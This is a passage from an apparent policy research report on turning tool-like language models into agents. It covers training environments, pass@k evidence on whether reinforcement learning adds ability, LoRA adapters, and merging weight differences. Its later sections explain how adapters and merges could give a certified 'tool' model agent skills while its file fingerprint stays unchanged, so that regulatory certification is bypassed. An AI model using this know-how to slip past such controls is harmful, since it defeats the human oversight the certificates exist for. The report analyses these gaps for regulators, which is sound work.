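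The kind of task can matter more than the number of tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 8,026 trajectories from single systems and another on 8,545 from connected systems. On MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on a wide range of real software tools, the first copy scored 29.2% and the second 47.2%. On another test of tool use, the first copy did better, scoring 54.5% to the second's 46.6%. The connected trajectories were about twice as long, which may partly explain these results.

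Fu and colleagues compared their environments with those of the older SWE-rebench by training the same models on trajectories from each. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training on their collection and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 66.0% to 63.4%. Their collection had more than twice as many environments, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

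Adding environments also appears to bring diminishing returns. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped tool-using agents more than going from 75 to 85. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that the benefit of additional environments fades quickly unless they are varied. A trainer seems to need dozens of well-chosen environments for a field, probably not thousands.

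### Whether skills carry over

A field's lack of training environments would matter less if agents could learn the skills they need in environments built for other fields. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this by training a model in one of five settings and evaluating it in the other four. The settings were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

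| Trained in | Shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the setting used for training and by about 3 points in other settings. Training in the grid world made the model much worse at shopping. But skills carried over very well within a setting. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

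This is the best evidence that every new field needs its own environments. But Xi and colleagues used small, older models and trained each in only one setting. When they mixed the settings, the model did consistently well across them. Broader training also seems to transfer better to new tasks. Raoof and colleagues trained an agent on computing questions and similar tasks, and it also became much better at working with medical records. Training on Yuan and colleagues' data raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on MCP-Atlas from 16.9% to 52.8%, although the data excluded that benchmark's tasks. Wang and colleagues' models had smaller gains of 2.0 and 3.7 points on a set of websites they had not trained on, but those models were already capable agents.

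The general habits of working as an agent probably carry over, and these are what a tool-like model lacks. Domain knowledge, such as what makes a good indemnity clause, has to come from somewhere else.

### Doing without new environments

Many trainers can use existing environments instead of building their own. Fu and colleagues have released all 45,320 of theirs, and Wang and colleagues have pledged to release theirs. Shared libraries make such collections easier to reuse. Prime Intellect runs one called the Environments Hub, and the company reports in its *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* that it used public environments from the Hub to test every model in its comparison. OpenEnv, which Meta helped to launch, offers a common interface for resetting environments and acting in them. Harbor, from the creators of Terminal-Bench, runs packaged tasks in containers.

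Reuse takes some work, because environments differ in how they reset and how they check results. Yuan and colleagues wrote adapters for eight families of existing environments, including a shopping site, a set of office tools and Terminal-Bench. These environments supplied 13,824 of their 30,395 trajectories.

Imitation doesn't need a verifier, as SERA showed with its unchecked trajectories. *SWE-World* also removes the container, replacing it with a model that predicts what the code would have done. Neither approach helps someone who wants to use reinforcement learning in a new field, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable score.

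### Which agents are cheap to train

Agents for software repair and command-line work are cheap to build because the tasks, verifiers and trajectories are already public. Agents that handle bookings, refunds or records through software tools now look nearly as cheap, because a program can check whether the right record changed, and models can create both the records and the checking program. Agents that operate a screen cost more because their training requires copies of applications that software can reset, but language models can now do much of the work of building those copies.

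Agents are expensive to train when only an expert can judge their work, such as reviewing contracts or advising a board. Reinforcement learning for such work depends on criteria that are costly to write and easy to get wrong, and Ultramarine is not yet good evidence that synthetic criteria are enough. Imitation is less affected, because a trainer could record a leading commercial model reviewing contracts and train on the results without scoring them. However, SERA's success with unchecked data covers only code, and a student model would copy its teacher's legal mistakes along with its habits. An official could reasonably doubt that anyone will cheaply train an expert contract reviewer without a teacher model. But a mediocre agent that works through a folder of contracts by itself is much easier to make, and it would be enough to invalidate a certificate that the model is a tool.

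## How far the base model limits the trained agent

Training can turn many models into agents, but not all of them into good ones. How good an agent can become depends on whether training teaches the model to solve tasks that were beyond it or only makes it reliable at tasks it already solved occasionally. If training only improves reliability, the model that an official certifies as a tool can already do, at least occasionally, nearly everything the later agent will be able to do.

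### Counting successes over many tries

Researchers try to tell these effects apart with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of its tries. The chance that 16 tries all fail is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one success in 16 tries (pass@16) is about 81%. If training raises the success rate on a single try (pass@1) from 10% to 60%, pass@16 rises from 81% to almost 100%. The untrained model would have reached 99.9% with 64 tries. Training has made the model much more useful, but the model could already solve the task without it.

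A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its average doesn't follow this formula. DeepSWE-Preview solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on one try and 71.0% at least once in 16. If every task had offered the same 42.2% chance, it would have solved nearly all of them within 16 tries.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success:

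pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A score of zero may mean that the model can't solve the task, or only that it rarely does. A model that solves a task on 1% of its attempts will fail 64 times in a row about half the time.

### The evidence that training only improves reliability

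Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all true base models that other researchers had trained with a reward for correct final answers. The trained models solved more problems when given a single try. As the number of tries per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

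The same thing happened within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

With hundreds of tries, a model might get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 of these hard problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the curves looked much the same there.

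They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, with nearly identical results. Each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets a ceiling, these methods fell far short of it.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its starting model at every value of k. Imitating a stronger model can apparently add ability that the starting model lacks.

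### Replies from the other side

One objection, made in *ProRL* (2025), is that the training runs were too short and that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. The fall in pass@256 during Yue and colleagues' run suggests otherwise, but they leave open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually overtake the starting model.

Another possibility is that the training problems were the wrong ones. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training had left room for improvement and the new tasks were difficult for the model but not out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, gives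 the model a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Further training can therefore raise a model's limit, although in this case the teacher's guidance contributed.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that how far the base model limits the trained agent depends on what the base model can already do. If it already produces complete solutions some of the time, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it can carry out every step but almost never combines them, the obstacle is composition. If it can't carry out some of the steps, it has to learn them first, usually from new data.

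Qu tested the idea on made-up tasks with three small models. Some versions of the models could perform every step reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

A capable tool-like model is probably closest to the composition case. It can explain a bug, write a correction and read an error message, but it can't reliably combine these steps in a loop for 50 turns. If this is the right case, a short round of imitation could enable much larger gains later than it produces itself. Golubev and colleagues' model fits this pattern. It first learned from its own rare successes, then improved a great deal with reinforcement learning.

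### The same question for agents

The mathematics results come from models that answer in one go. An agent also gets information from its environment, so it might learn things that resampling would never reveal. However, the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the starting models' limits as "largely unbreached". It attributes this to models learning mostly from their own attempts, having a vast number of possible actions and rarely receiving a reward.

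Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another by imitating worked solutions to the same 200. Each model then made 64 tries at every test question, with up to five searches per try. The table shows how many of the 100 questions in each group each model solved at least once.

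| Questions | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, one depending on the other | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question of the last kind might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. On these questions, the trained model scored slightly lower than the untrained one with a single try (33.5% against 36.3%), but overtook it as the number of tries grew. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

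That conclusion rests on a small effect. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained one never solved, and lost one that the untrained one had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. In their own analysis, Zhai and colleagues also describe the training as shifting the model toward strategies it already had.

Their evidence comparing reinforcement learning with imitation is stronger. Nine of the dependent questions could be solved only by the reinforcement learning model and one only by the imitation model. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Imitation had made the model repetitive. In 64 tries at a question, it used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the untrained model. But the imitation model learned from 200 solutions built from the dataset's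 annotations, not from a strong agent's trajectories, so this is weak evidence against the larger imitation projects.

The effect is larger in software repair. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding agent and tested it on 270 held-out SWE-bench Verified problems. After imitation, the agent solved 35.2% of them on a single try, up from 31.9%, and 51.1% at least once in eight tries, up from 46.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 to 43.0% and pass@8 to 60.7%. Pass@8 rose more than pass@1 overall, whereas it should have risen less if training had only made the agent more reliable.

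Eight tries are too few to settle the matter, since Yue and colleagues' untrained models often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. Another result from Mohsin and colleagues suggests that the untrained agent could solve more problems than its pass@8 implies. When they gave it eight different sets of instructions on how to approach a repair, it solved 61.0% of all 500 problems at least once. That is about the same as the trained agent's pass@8, though on a different set of problems. Training may have taught the agent to vary its approach by itself, which is useful but doesn't require much new programming ability.

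### One recipe, several starting models

A more practical test is to apply the same training to different starting models and see whether the weaker ones catch up. *Tmax* does this with four Qwen models, using reinforcement learning on thousands of generated command-line tasks, without any imitation training beforehand. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, measured in the same harness.

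| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.5 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.5 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7 | 44.9 | 2.2 |

Training didn't change the models' ranking. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untrained 9-billion one, but the trained 9-billion model still scored almost ten points lower than the untrained 27-billion one. The largest model also belongs to a newer generation, and the researchers suspect that its developer had already given it extra training, which would explain why it gained so little from this training.

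These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the original version, from June 2026, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21.1% to 27.2% after training, and the 27-billion model's rose from 39.6% to 42.7%. The 9-billion model's gain roughly doubled in the revised version, from the same starting weights, so the starting model had not limited the first attempt. The 27-billion model's untrained score in the revised version equals its trained score in the original, so its gain is no larger than the difference between two rounds of testing.

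Base models of similar size can perform very differently after training. *Tmax* also reports results for Qwen3-8B, a previous-generation model that was given a round of imitation training first. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 1.1% to 5.2%. Qwen3.5-9B, which is only slightly larger, scored 16.1% before training and 28.8% after.

Other projects show the same ordering. Song and colleagues report that one pipeline brought Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified but a 4-billion-parameter model to only 33.4%. Together AI's 4-billion-parameter model scored 16 points lower than its 32-billion-parameter model. Mohsin and colleagues' trained agent solved none of the 113 tasks in the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark, whereas Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of similar size, solved 37.2% before Liu and colleagues trained it.

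A model's score as an agent before training is a much poorer guide to its score after training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B initially scored about 6% on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-32B about 24%, but the best trained versions of both scored near 60%. The older model evidently contained a lot of programming knowledge that its first score didn't reflect.

### What else differs between starting models

Newer models may do better because they contain more knowledge, or because their developers have already trained them on agent work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining, a stage between the main training on text and the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Ordinary training text contains almost no records of agents at work. For recent coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, midtraining adds hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents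 and agent data. Even a "base model" from 2026 may therefore have been trained on a great many agent trajectories.

This early exposure has lasting effects. In *MidTool* (2026), models midtrained on tool use started reinforcement learning with higher rewards than models that were not. The others nearly caught up on the training tasks but remained clearly behind on three separate benchmarks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier mathematics experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe worked well on Qwen but failed on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to midtraining that had already taught Qwen to check and correct its own work.

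The opposite experiment holds the base model fixed and changes the later training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a base model that Nvidia had already turned into another product. The new model scored 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.5% and 38.8% for the earlier product. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size, scored 40.5% and 69.2%. The new model still beat Qwen on several tests of mathematics and competitive programming, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a strong agent. The paper identifies pretraining and agent practice as areas for improvement, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

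The choice of teacher models also makes it harder to judge how much the base model matters, because training on the same teacher trajectories can improve one model and worsen another. *Tmax* combined about 327,000 published and new trajectories, and imitating them raised Qwen3-8B from 7.3% to 16.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B from 41.9% to 31.3%. The paper suggests that some of the teachers may have been too weak for the newer model. Training that includes imitation may therefore make a weak base model look closer to a strong one than it would with better teachers.

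The harness can also change scores by more than the gains under study, as in other comparisons between projects. The *Tmax* results are reasonably safe from this problem, at least for the 9-billion-parameter model, which improved by 9 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench Lite in each of four harnesses.

### What this implies for certificates

If the base model largely determines how capable the trained agent can become, certifying a strong general model as a tool is riskier than its score as an agent suggests. In that case, the weights already contain most of what the later agent needs, and the missing part is easier to add.

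An official could learn more by giving the model many tries at each task in a good harness. Reinforcement learning might make the model reliable at tasks it solves only once in 64 tries. Qu cites research in which pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, predicted the results of reinforcement learning much better at large k than the model's accuracy before training did. But a low pass@k would not prove that a model is safe to certify. The model might have the necessary skills but fail to combine them, which a little imitation training would fix, or it might gain the missing ability from a teacher.

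Small, weak models are better prospects for certification, though their margin below a threshold can shrink quickly. In the original version of *Tmax*, training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 2.3% to 2.9%. In the revised version, the same model reached 9.4%, just under a 10% threshold. Together AI's 4-billion-parameter agent scored 43.0%, slightly higher than DeepSWE-Preview, an agent from the year before that was eight times its size. A weak model may become a better agent than a regulator expected, even if it remains weaker than its rivals.

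### Very long tasks

New ability becomes harder to distinguish from better reliability on very long tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 200-step task less than once in a billion tries, so it would appear incapable of the longer task in any realistic test. If training on short tasks raises the 90% to 99%, the model finishes the 20-step task 82% of the time and the 200-step task 13% of the time. The same improvement in reliability that makes the model more consistent on the short task produces what looks like a new ability on the long one.

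Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so the true figures would differ. Long tasks may also require skills that short ones never teach, such as keeping to a plan after the early work has dropped out of the context window. The experiments so far can't show how much this matters. Zhai and colleagues' questions needed only two searches. *Tmax* allowed at most 64 tool calls per attempt during training and reported that training became less stable once attempts exceeded about ten turns.

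Pass@k also takes a lot of computing to measure on tasks this long. Sixty-four tries at one task that takes an agent a day would use 64 days of computing, and a score of zero still wouldn't show whether the model lacked the ability or made too many small mistakes. If an official certified a model because it failed at week-long projects, that failure might disappear once the model became more reliable on much shorter tasks.

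## Adapters and merged models that add agent skills

Someone can turn a model into an agent by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They can publish only these extra weights, and anyone who has the original model can download the adapter and load the two together. This is awkward for regulators because the certified file doesn't change.

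### How low-rank adaptation works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and the model works by multiplying its internal state by one matrix after another. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, replaces a matrix W with:

W′ = W + γBA

W is the original matrix, which stays fixed while training adjusts only B and A. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so their product BA has the same dimensions as W. The rank, r, is the width of B and the height of A. The constant γ scales BA, and trainers usually set it to α/r, where α is a number they choose. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

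Suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, which makes 26,214,400 weights. At rank 32, B and A have 5,120 × 32 = 163,840 weights each, or 327,680 together, which is 1.25% of the number in W. However, BA can change the matrix in at most 32 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could change it in all 5,120.

Adapters are therefore usually small files. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, described in FriendliAI's *qwen3.8 27b merged*, had 108.8 million trained weights, or 0.40% of the total. At two bytes per weight, that is about 218 megabytes, compared with 55 gigabytes for the model. A rank-64 adapter for the same model, listed in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B Lora 20260826*, is about 934 megabytes. One of the files in Lambent's *Mira-v1.24-27B-adapters* is much larger, at 5.12 gigabytes.

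The memory saving matters more to whoever does the training. For every weight it adjusts, training software usually stores a gradient (the direction in which to move the weight) and two running averages of past gradients. If each of these three numbers takes four bytes, full fine-tuning of a 27.5-billion-parameter model needs about 385 gigabytes, not counting memory for the text being processed. With the rank-16 adapter, the total is about 57 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the unchanged model. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the unchanged weights, typically to four bits each, which reduces them to about 14 gigabytes. A high-end gaming card can hold that, although long trajectories need much more memory.

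The saving in computation is smaller. For an N × N matrix, one training pass takes about 3N² multiplications with full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with an adapter. In the example above, the adapter takes 68% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

### When an adapter is enough

For some years researchers disagreed about how much performance is lost by using an adapter to make these savings. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every condition.

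In imitation training on small and medium-sized datasets, adapters with enough capacity matched full fine-tuning. They learned more slowly when a dataset exceeded their capacity. Two choices made a large difference. Adapters had to cover the matrices that hold most of the model's weights, whereas many earlier projects had adapted only the attention matrices, which relate words to one another. Adapters also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A trainer who got either choice wrong might blame adapters for the poor result.

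In reinforcement learning, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by counting information. When a model imitates a text, every token tells it something. When it learns from a reward that arrives once at the end, a whole attempt tells it only whether that attempt passed, which is at most one bit. One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

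10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, far more than enough to store 320,000 bits. The bit count is an upper limit, because groups of attempts that all fail or all succeed supply no information.

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, reproduced the rank-1 result with a 3-billion-parameter model in a guide also titled *LoRA Without Regret*. *TinyLoRA*, from researchers at Meta, reports 91% on a set of school mathematics problems after training only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Thirteen numbers can't contain much mathematics, so they most likely brought out an ability the model already had. Qwen2.5's original training had included data that improved its mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its own school mathematics runs.

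These reinforcement learning results all come from mathematics, but the counting argument should apply to agents too, because most of them also get one reward per attempt. DeepSWE-Preview's score nearly doubled over roughly 102,000 training attempts, though the pass-or-fail rewards supplied at most 102,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, about the size of a few pages of plain text. This fits the view that the starting model supplies most of a trained agent's ability, but doesn't prove it, because the limit applies to the information in the rewards and not to how much the model's behavior can change in response. For example, a few bits that favor checking each edit could let a model combine skills it had never managed to combine.

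Imitation needs more capacity, but probably not more than an adapter has. Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which models stored about two bits per weight, and notes that training text usually carries about one bit per token. If each of the 25,224 trajectories behind the best SERA model ran to 32,000 tokens, they would hold about 807 million bits in total. At two bits per weight, a rank-64 adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model could store about 870 million. The 807 million figure overstates what the adapter must store, since it doesn't need to memorize the trajectories word for word, and trainers normally skip the text that came from tools.

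### Hugging Face's harness adapters

The best-documented agent adapters appeared in November 2026 with Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026). A harness adapter teaches a model to work in one harness. Burtenshaw and Younes B (2026) explain in *Harness Adapters for All, Now!* that a model with little practice in a harness can waste time working out the harness's tools by trial and error.

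The company used reinforcement learning to train three adapters for Qwen3.8-27B, one inside each of the harnesses pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode. Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted」コード・端末操作特化LoRAアダプター* (2026) relays the technical details of the pi adapter, which has rank 32 and covers both the attention matrices and the larger matrices. The reward was the verifier's verdict plus a small bonus for using tools efficiently. The team planned 1,000 training steps but stopped at 191 and released the version from step 160.

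On 86 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the adapter raised the model's score from 39.5% to 55.8%. The model solved 16 tasks that it had failed before and failed two that it had solved. The team had used some of these tasks to choose which version to release, which could have inflated the result, but the gain was just as large on the other 68.

The gain on SWE-bench Pro looks even larger. 林 (2026), in *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成*, reported a rise from 39.2% to 64.7%. Those figures are correct, but they cover only 51 hard tasks rather than the whole benchmark, so the score rose from 20 tasks to 33. The model also had its "thinking" turned off, so it did not write out long reasoning before acting. The table gives the scores, in percent, with thinking off and at a high setting. Its Terminal-Bench figures differ slightly from the ones above because they come from a separate comparison.

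| Model | Thinking | SWE-bench Pro (51 hard tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| Original | High | 64.7 | 54.2 |
| With adapter | Off | 64.7 | 56.6 |
| With adapter | High | 66.7 | 56.6 |

Anyone could have got the same SWE-bench Pro score from the original model by turning thinking on. The adapter mainly makes the model more efficient. The adapted model typically wrote 7,900 tokens per task, against 34,400 for the original with thinking on. In one task the original kept repeating searches until it hit the limit of 100 steps, while the adapted model found the function, edited it, ran the tests and fixed the last failure in eight tool calls. Vats and Golev found that changing the harness altered the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40 but moved the success rate by at most 8 points. Efficiency may therefore be the easiest thing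 for a harness adapter to improve.

A model that solves 39% of these tasks before training is already an agent, so this experiment shows training improving an agent rather than turning a tool into one. But if officials had set a threshold of 50% on these tasks and tested the original model with thinking off, they would have certified a model that scored well above the threshold in another mode.

The method has already been used on a second model. Burtenshaw and Younes B describe adapters that fit Inkling 2 Mini to six harnesses, and they offer the recipe for other models.

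### Adapters made by individuals

Individuals also make adapters for agents, with mixed results. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026) is a candid account by a first-time blogger who trained several by imitation. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks that the model solved.

| Harness | Original model | First adapter | Second adapter |
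|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 24.7 | 34.8 | 23.6 |
| Pi | 42.7 | 28.1 | 40.5 |

Three of the four adapters made the model worse or failed to improve it. The first adapter for Pi was trained on about 1,600 trajectories, mostly from closed commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. The second was trained on about 1,200 trajectories from open models, with the reasoning included, and regained most of the performance lost with the first. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that reasoning is essential in training data. The OpenHands results conflict with that finding, because the adapter trained without reasoning did better there.

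Each figure comes from a single run, and the conditions varied. The second Pi adapter had one hour per task, while the original model had three. With 89 tasks, chance could easily explain the ten-point gain in OpenHands, and the 15-point drop in Pi is only borderline statistically significant. The drop is still believable, because training on mixed trajectories also lowered the score of the already capable Qwen3.5-9B in *Tmax*. Imitation seems to be a risky way to improve a model that is already a good agent, and Hugging Face may have done better in Pi partly because it used reinforcement learning.

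kfallah, in *Qwen3.5-9B TerminalBench-2 on-policy distillation LoRA*, tried a method between the two. The smaller model attempts the tasks itself, and a larger teacher model then rates every token it wrote:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token of its own attempts, not just one score at the end.

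After four training steps, the adapter had reduced the average attempt from 53.6 turns to 29.4, close to the teacher's 28.5. Successes rose only from 11 to 14 out of 51 attempts, compared with the teacher's 25. This gain is uncertain because only about three of the 17 test tasks were of a difficulty that could reveal a change. The run was supposed to last 15 steps, but kfallah stopped it when the model's output grew to five times its original length and a third of the attempts overflowed the context window.

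The nearest thing to a conversion is showlab's *Show-Harness VLMs*, a set of robotics adapters for models that normally answer questions about pictures. With an adapter, the model looks at two camera views and replies with a single token that stands for a movement, such as 2 centimeters in one direction. Software carries out the movement and sends new pictures. The adapter for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is 87 megabytes. The change from answering to acting is real but narrow, because the model picks one small movement at a time and does not have to write commands or diagnose a failed repair. An official who had tested these models only on software tasks would have had no reason to expect this change.

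### Merging models

A trained adapter can stay in a separate file, or its owner can compute W + γBA once for each matrix and save the result as an ordinary model. DanielTobi0 made *qwen3.8-27b-merged* the second way, so its users have no adapter to load. People can use the same arithmetic to combine the work of several trainers without doing any training themselves.

The general form is called task arithmetic. Subtract a model's starting weights from its weights after training, and the difference, Δ, is a record of what the training changed. Then add that difference to another model:

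Δ = W(agent) − W(start)

W(new) = W(other) + λΔ

The factor λ sets how strongly the change from agent training is applied. If one weight went from 0.50 to 0.53 during agent training, and the corresponding weight in the other model is 0.48, the new weight at full strength (λ = 1) is 0.51. A LoRA adapter requires no subtraction, because γBA is already the difference. The calculation needs no training data and runs on an ordinary computer.

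Both models must have the same structure, and in practice they must also descend from the same model. A weight's effect depends on the weights around it, so a change that helps one model is close to random noise in a model trained separately. This is why the pi adapter works only on Qwen3.8-27B.

Related models are common, though, which gives certifiers a specific reason to worry. Suppose a company releases a base model and a conversational version that an official certifies as a tool. Somebody else trains the base model into an agent and publishes it. A third person could subtract the base model's weights from the agent's and add the difference to the certified tool's. If this worked, the tool would gain agent skills without being trained on agent tasks, and the third person would have spent almost nothing.

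Whether it works depends on how the changes interact. When a merged model processes an input x, each matrix produces:

W′x = Wx + λ₁Δ₁x + λ₂Δ₂x

The two skills coexist if Δ₂x is close to zero on the inputs where the first skill matters, and vice versa. If both changes are large on the same inputs, they interfere, cancelling out if they are opposite and adding up if they are similar. A habit that three adapters all learned, such as editing files early, would therefore be three times as strong as any of their trainers intended. Averaging the adapters avoids this but reduces anything only one of them learned to a third of its strength.

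There is also a simple way to get the arithmetic wrong. Someone who adds the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and then multiplies the sums, gets:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms are not part of either adapter, and no training ever tested their effect.

Hugging Face merged its adapters for pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode into one "super adapter" meant to work in all three harnesses. The conditions for merging were nearly ideal because the three adapters share a starting model and a training method. 林 gives no score for the combination, so it is unclear how much of each adapter's gain survived. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* illustrates the alternative, which is to train a single adapter in many harnesses from the start.

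Featherless' *Eintopf-Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) describes a model into which a user called DragonBophades merged nine adapters at full strength. The merged model did modestly better at multiple-choice reasoning, but its use of tools did not change significantly. The description concludes that stacking adapters isn't necessarily better than using one, particularly for behavior. This is a crude way to merge, so the result is weak evidence about more careful methods.

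Both merges started from a model that could already act, so neither tests the case that should concern a certifier, in which someone adds the weight difference from an agent to a model that is still a tool.

### What a regulator would regulate

An authority that certifies a model needs a way to identify it. The obvious one is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. An adapter gets around this check without any deception, because the user's software adds it after loading the certified file, which keeps the right fingerprint. The authority would have to certify what runs rather than the stored file, and it can't see what runs on a private computer.

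An authority could try to regulate adapters as models in their own right. But an adapter does nothing by itself, so an examiner would have to test it with its base model, in a suitable harness. Nine adapters for one model can be combined in 511 ways, not counting the original model alone or the choice of strengths. In *qwen36-threehf-sft-adapter*, O'Farrell published an adapter without running it on the tests set aside for it, and an authority could hardly expect every hobbyist to do more.

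A modification's size is a poor basis for exempting it. A rule that exempted modifications training less than 1% of a model's weights would exempt the rank-16 adapter above, which trains 0.40%. Merging that adapter, though, changes nearly every weight in each matrix it covers, because the product BA fills the whole matrix. A more basic objection is that even a tiny modification can have a large effect, as training only 13 numbers did in *TinyLoRA*.

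Websites that host adapters are easier to supervise than the people who make adapters. Removing a popular harness adapter from Hugging Face would inconvenience many users but would not stop determined ones, because a 200-megabyte adapter is as easy to share as a short video. Copying a 55-gigabyte model to a new host takes more effort.

When someone publishes an agent as an adapter, the adapter is separate from the original model, so an examiner can run the model with and without it and measure what the modifier contributed. That would help a court divide responsibility between the developer and the modifier. An examiner can make the same comparison for a merged model only if they know which model it came from.

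Anyone might load a new adapter into the model or merge in a close relative's agent training. An authority that issued a reach certificate would therefore have to monitor what people publish for the model and its close relatives for as long as the certificate was in force.

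## How much expertise the work takes

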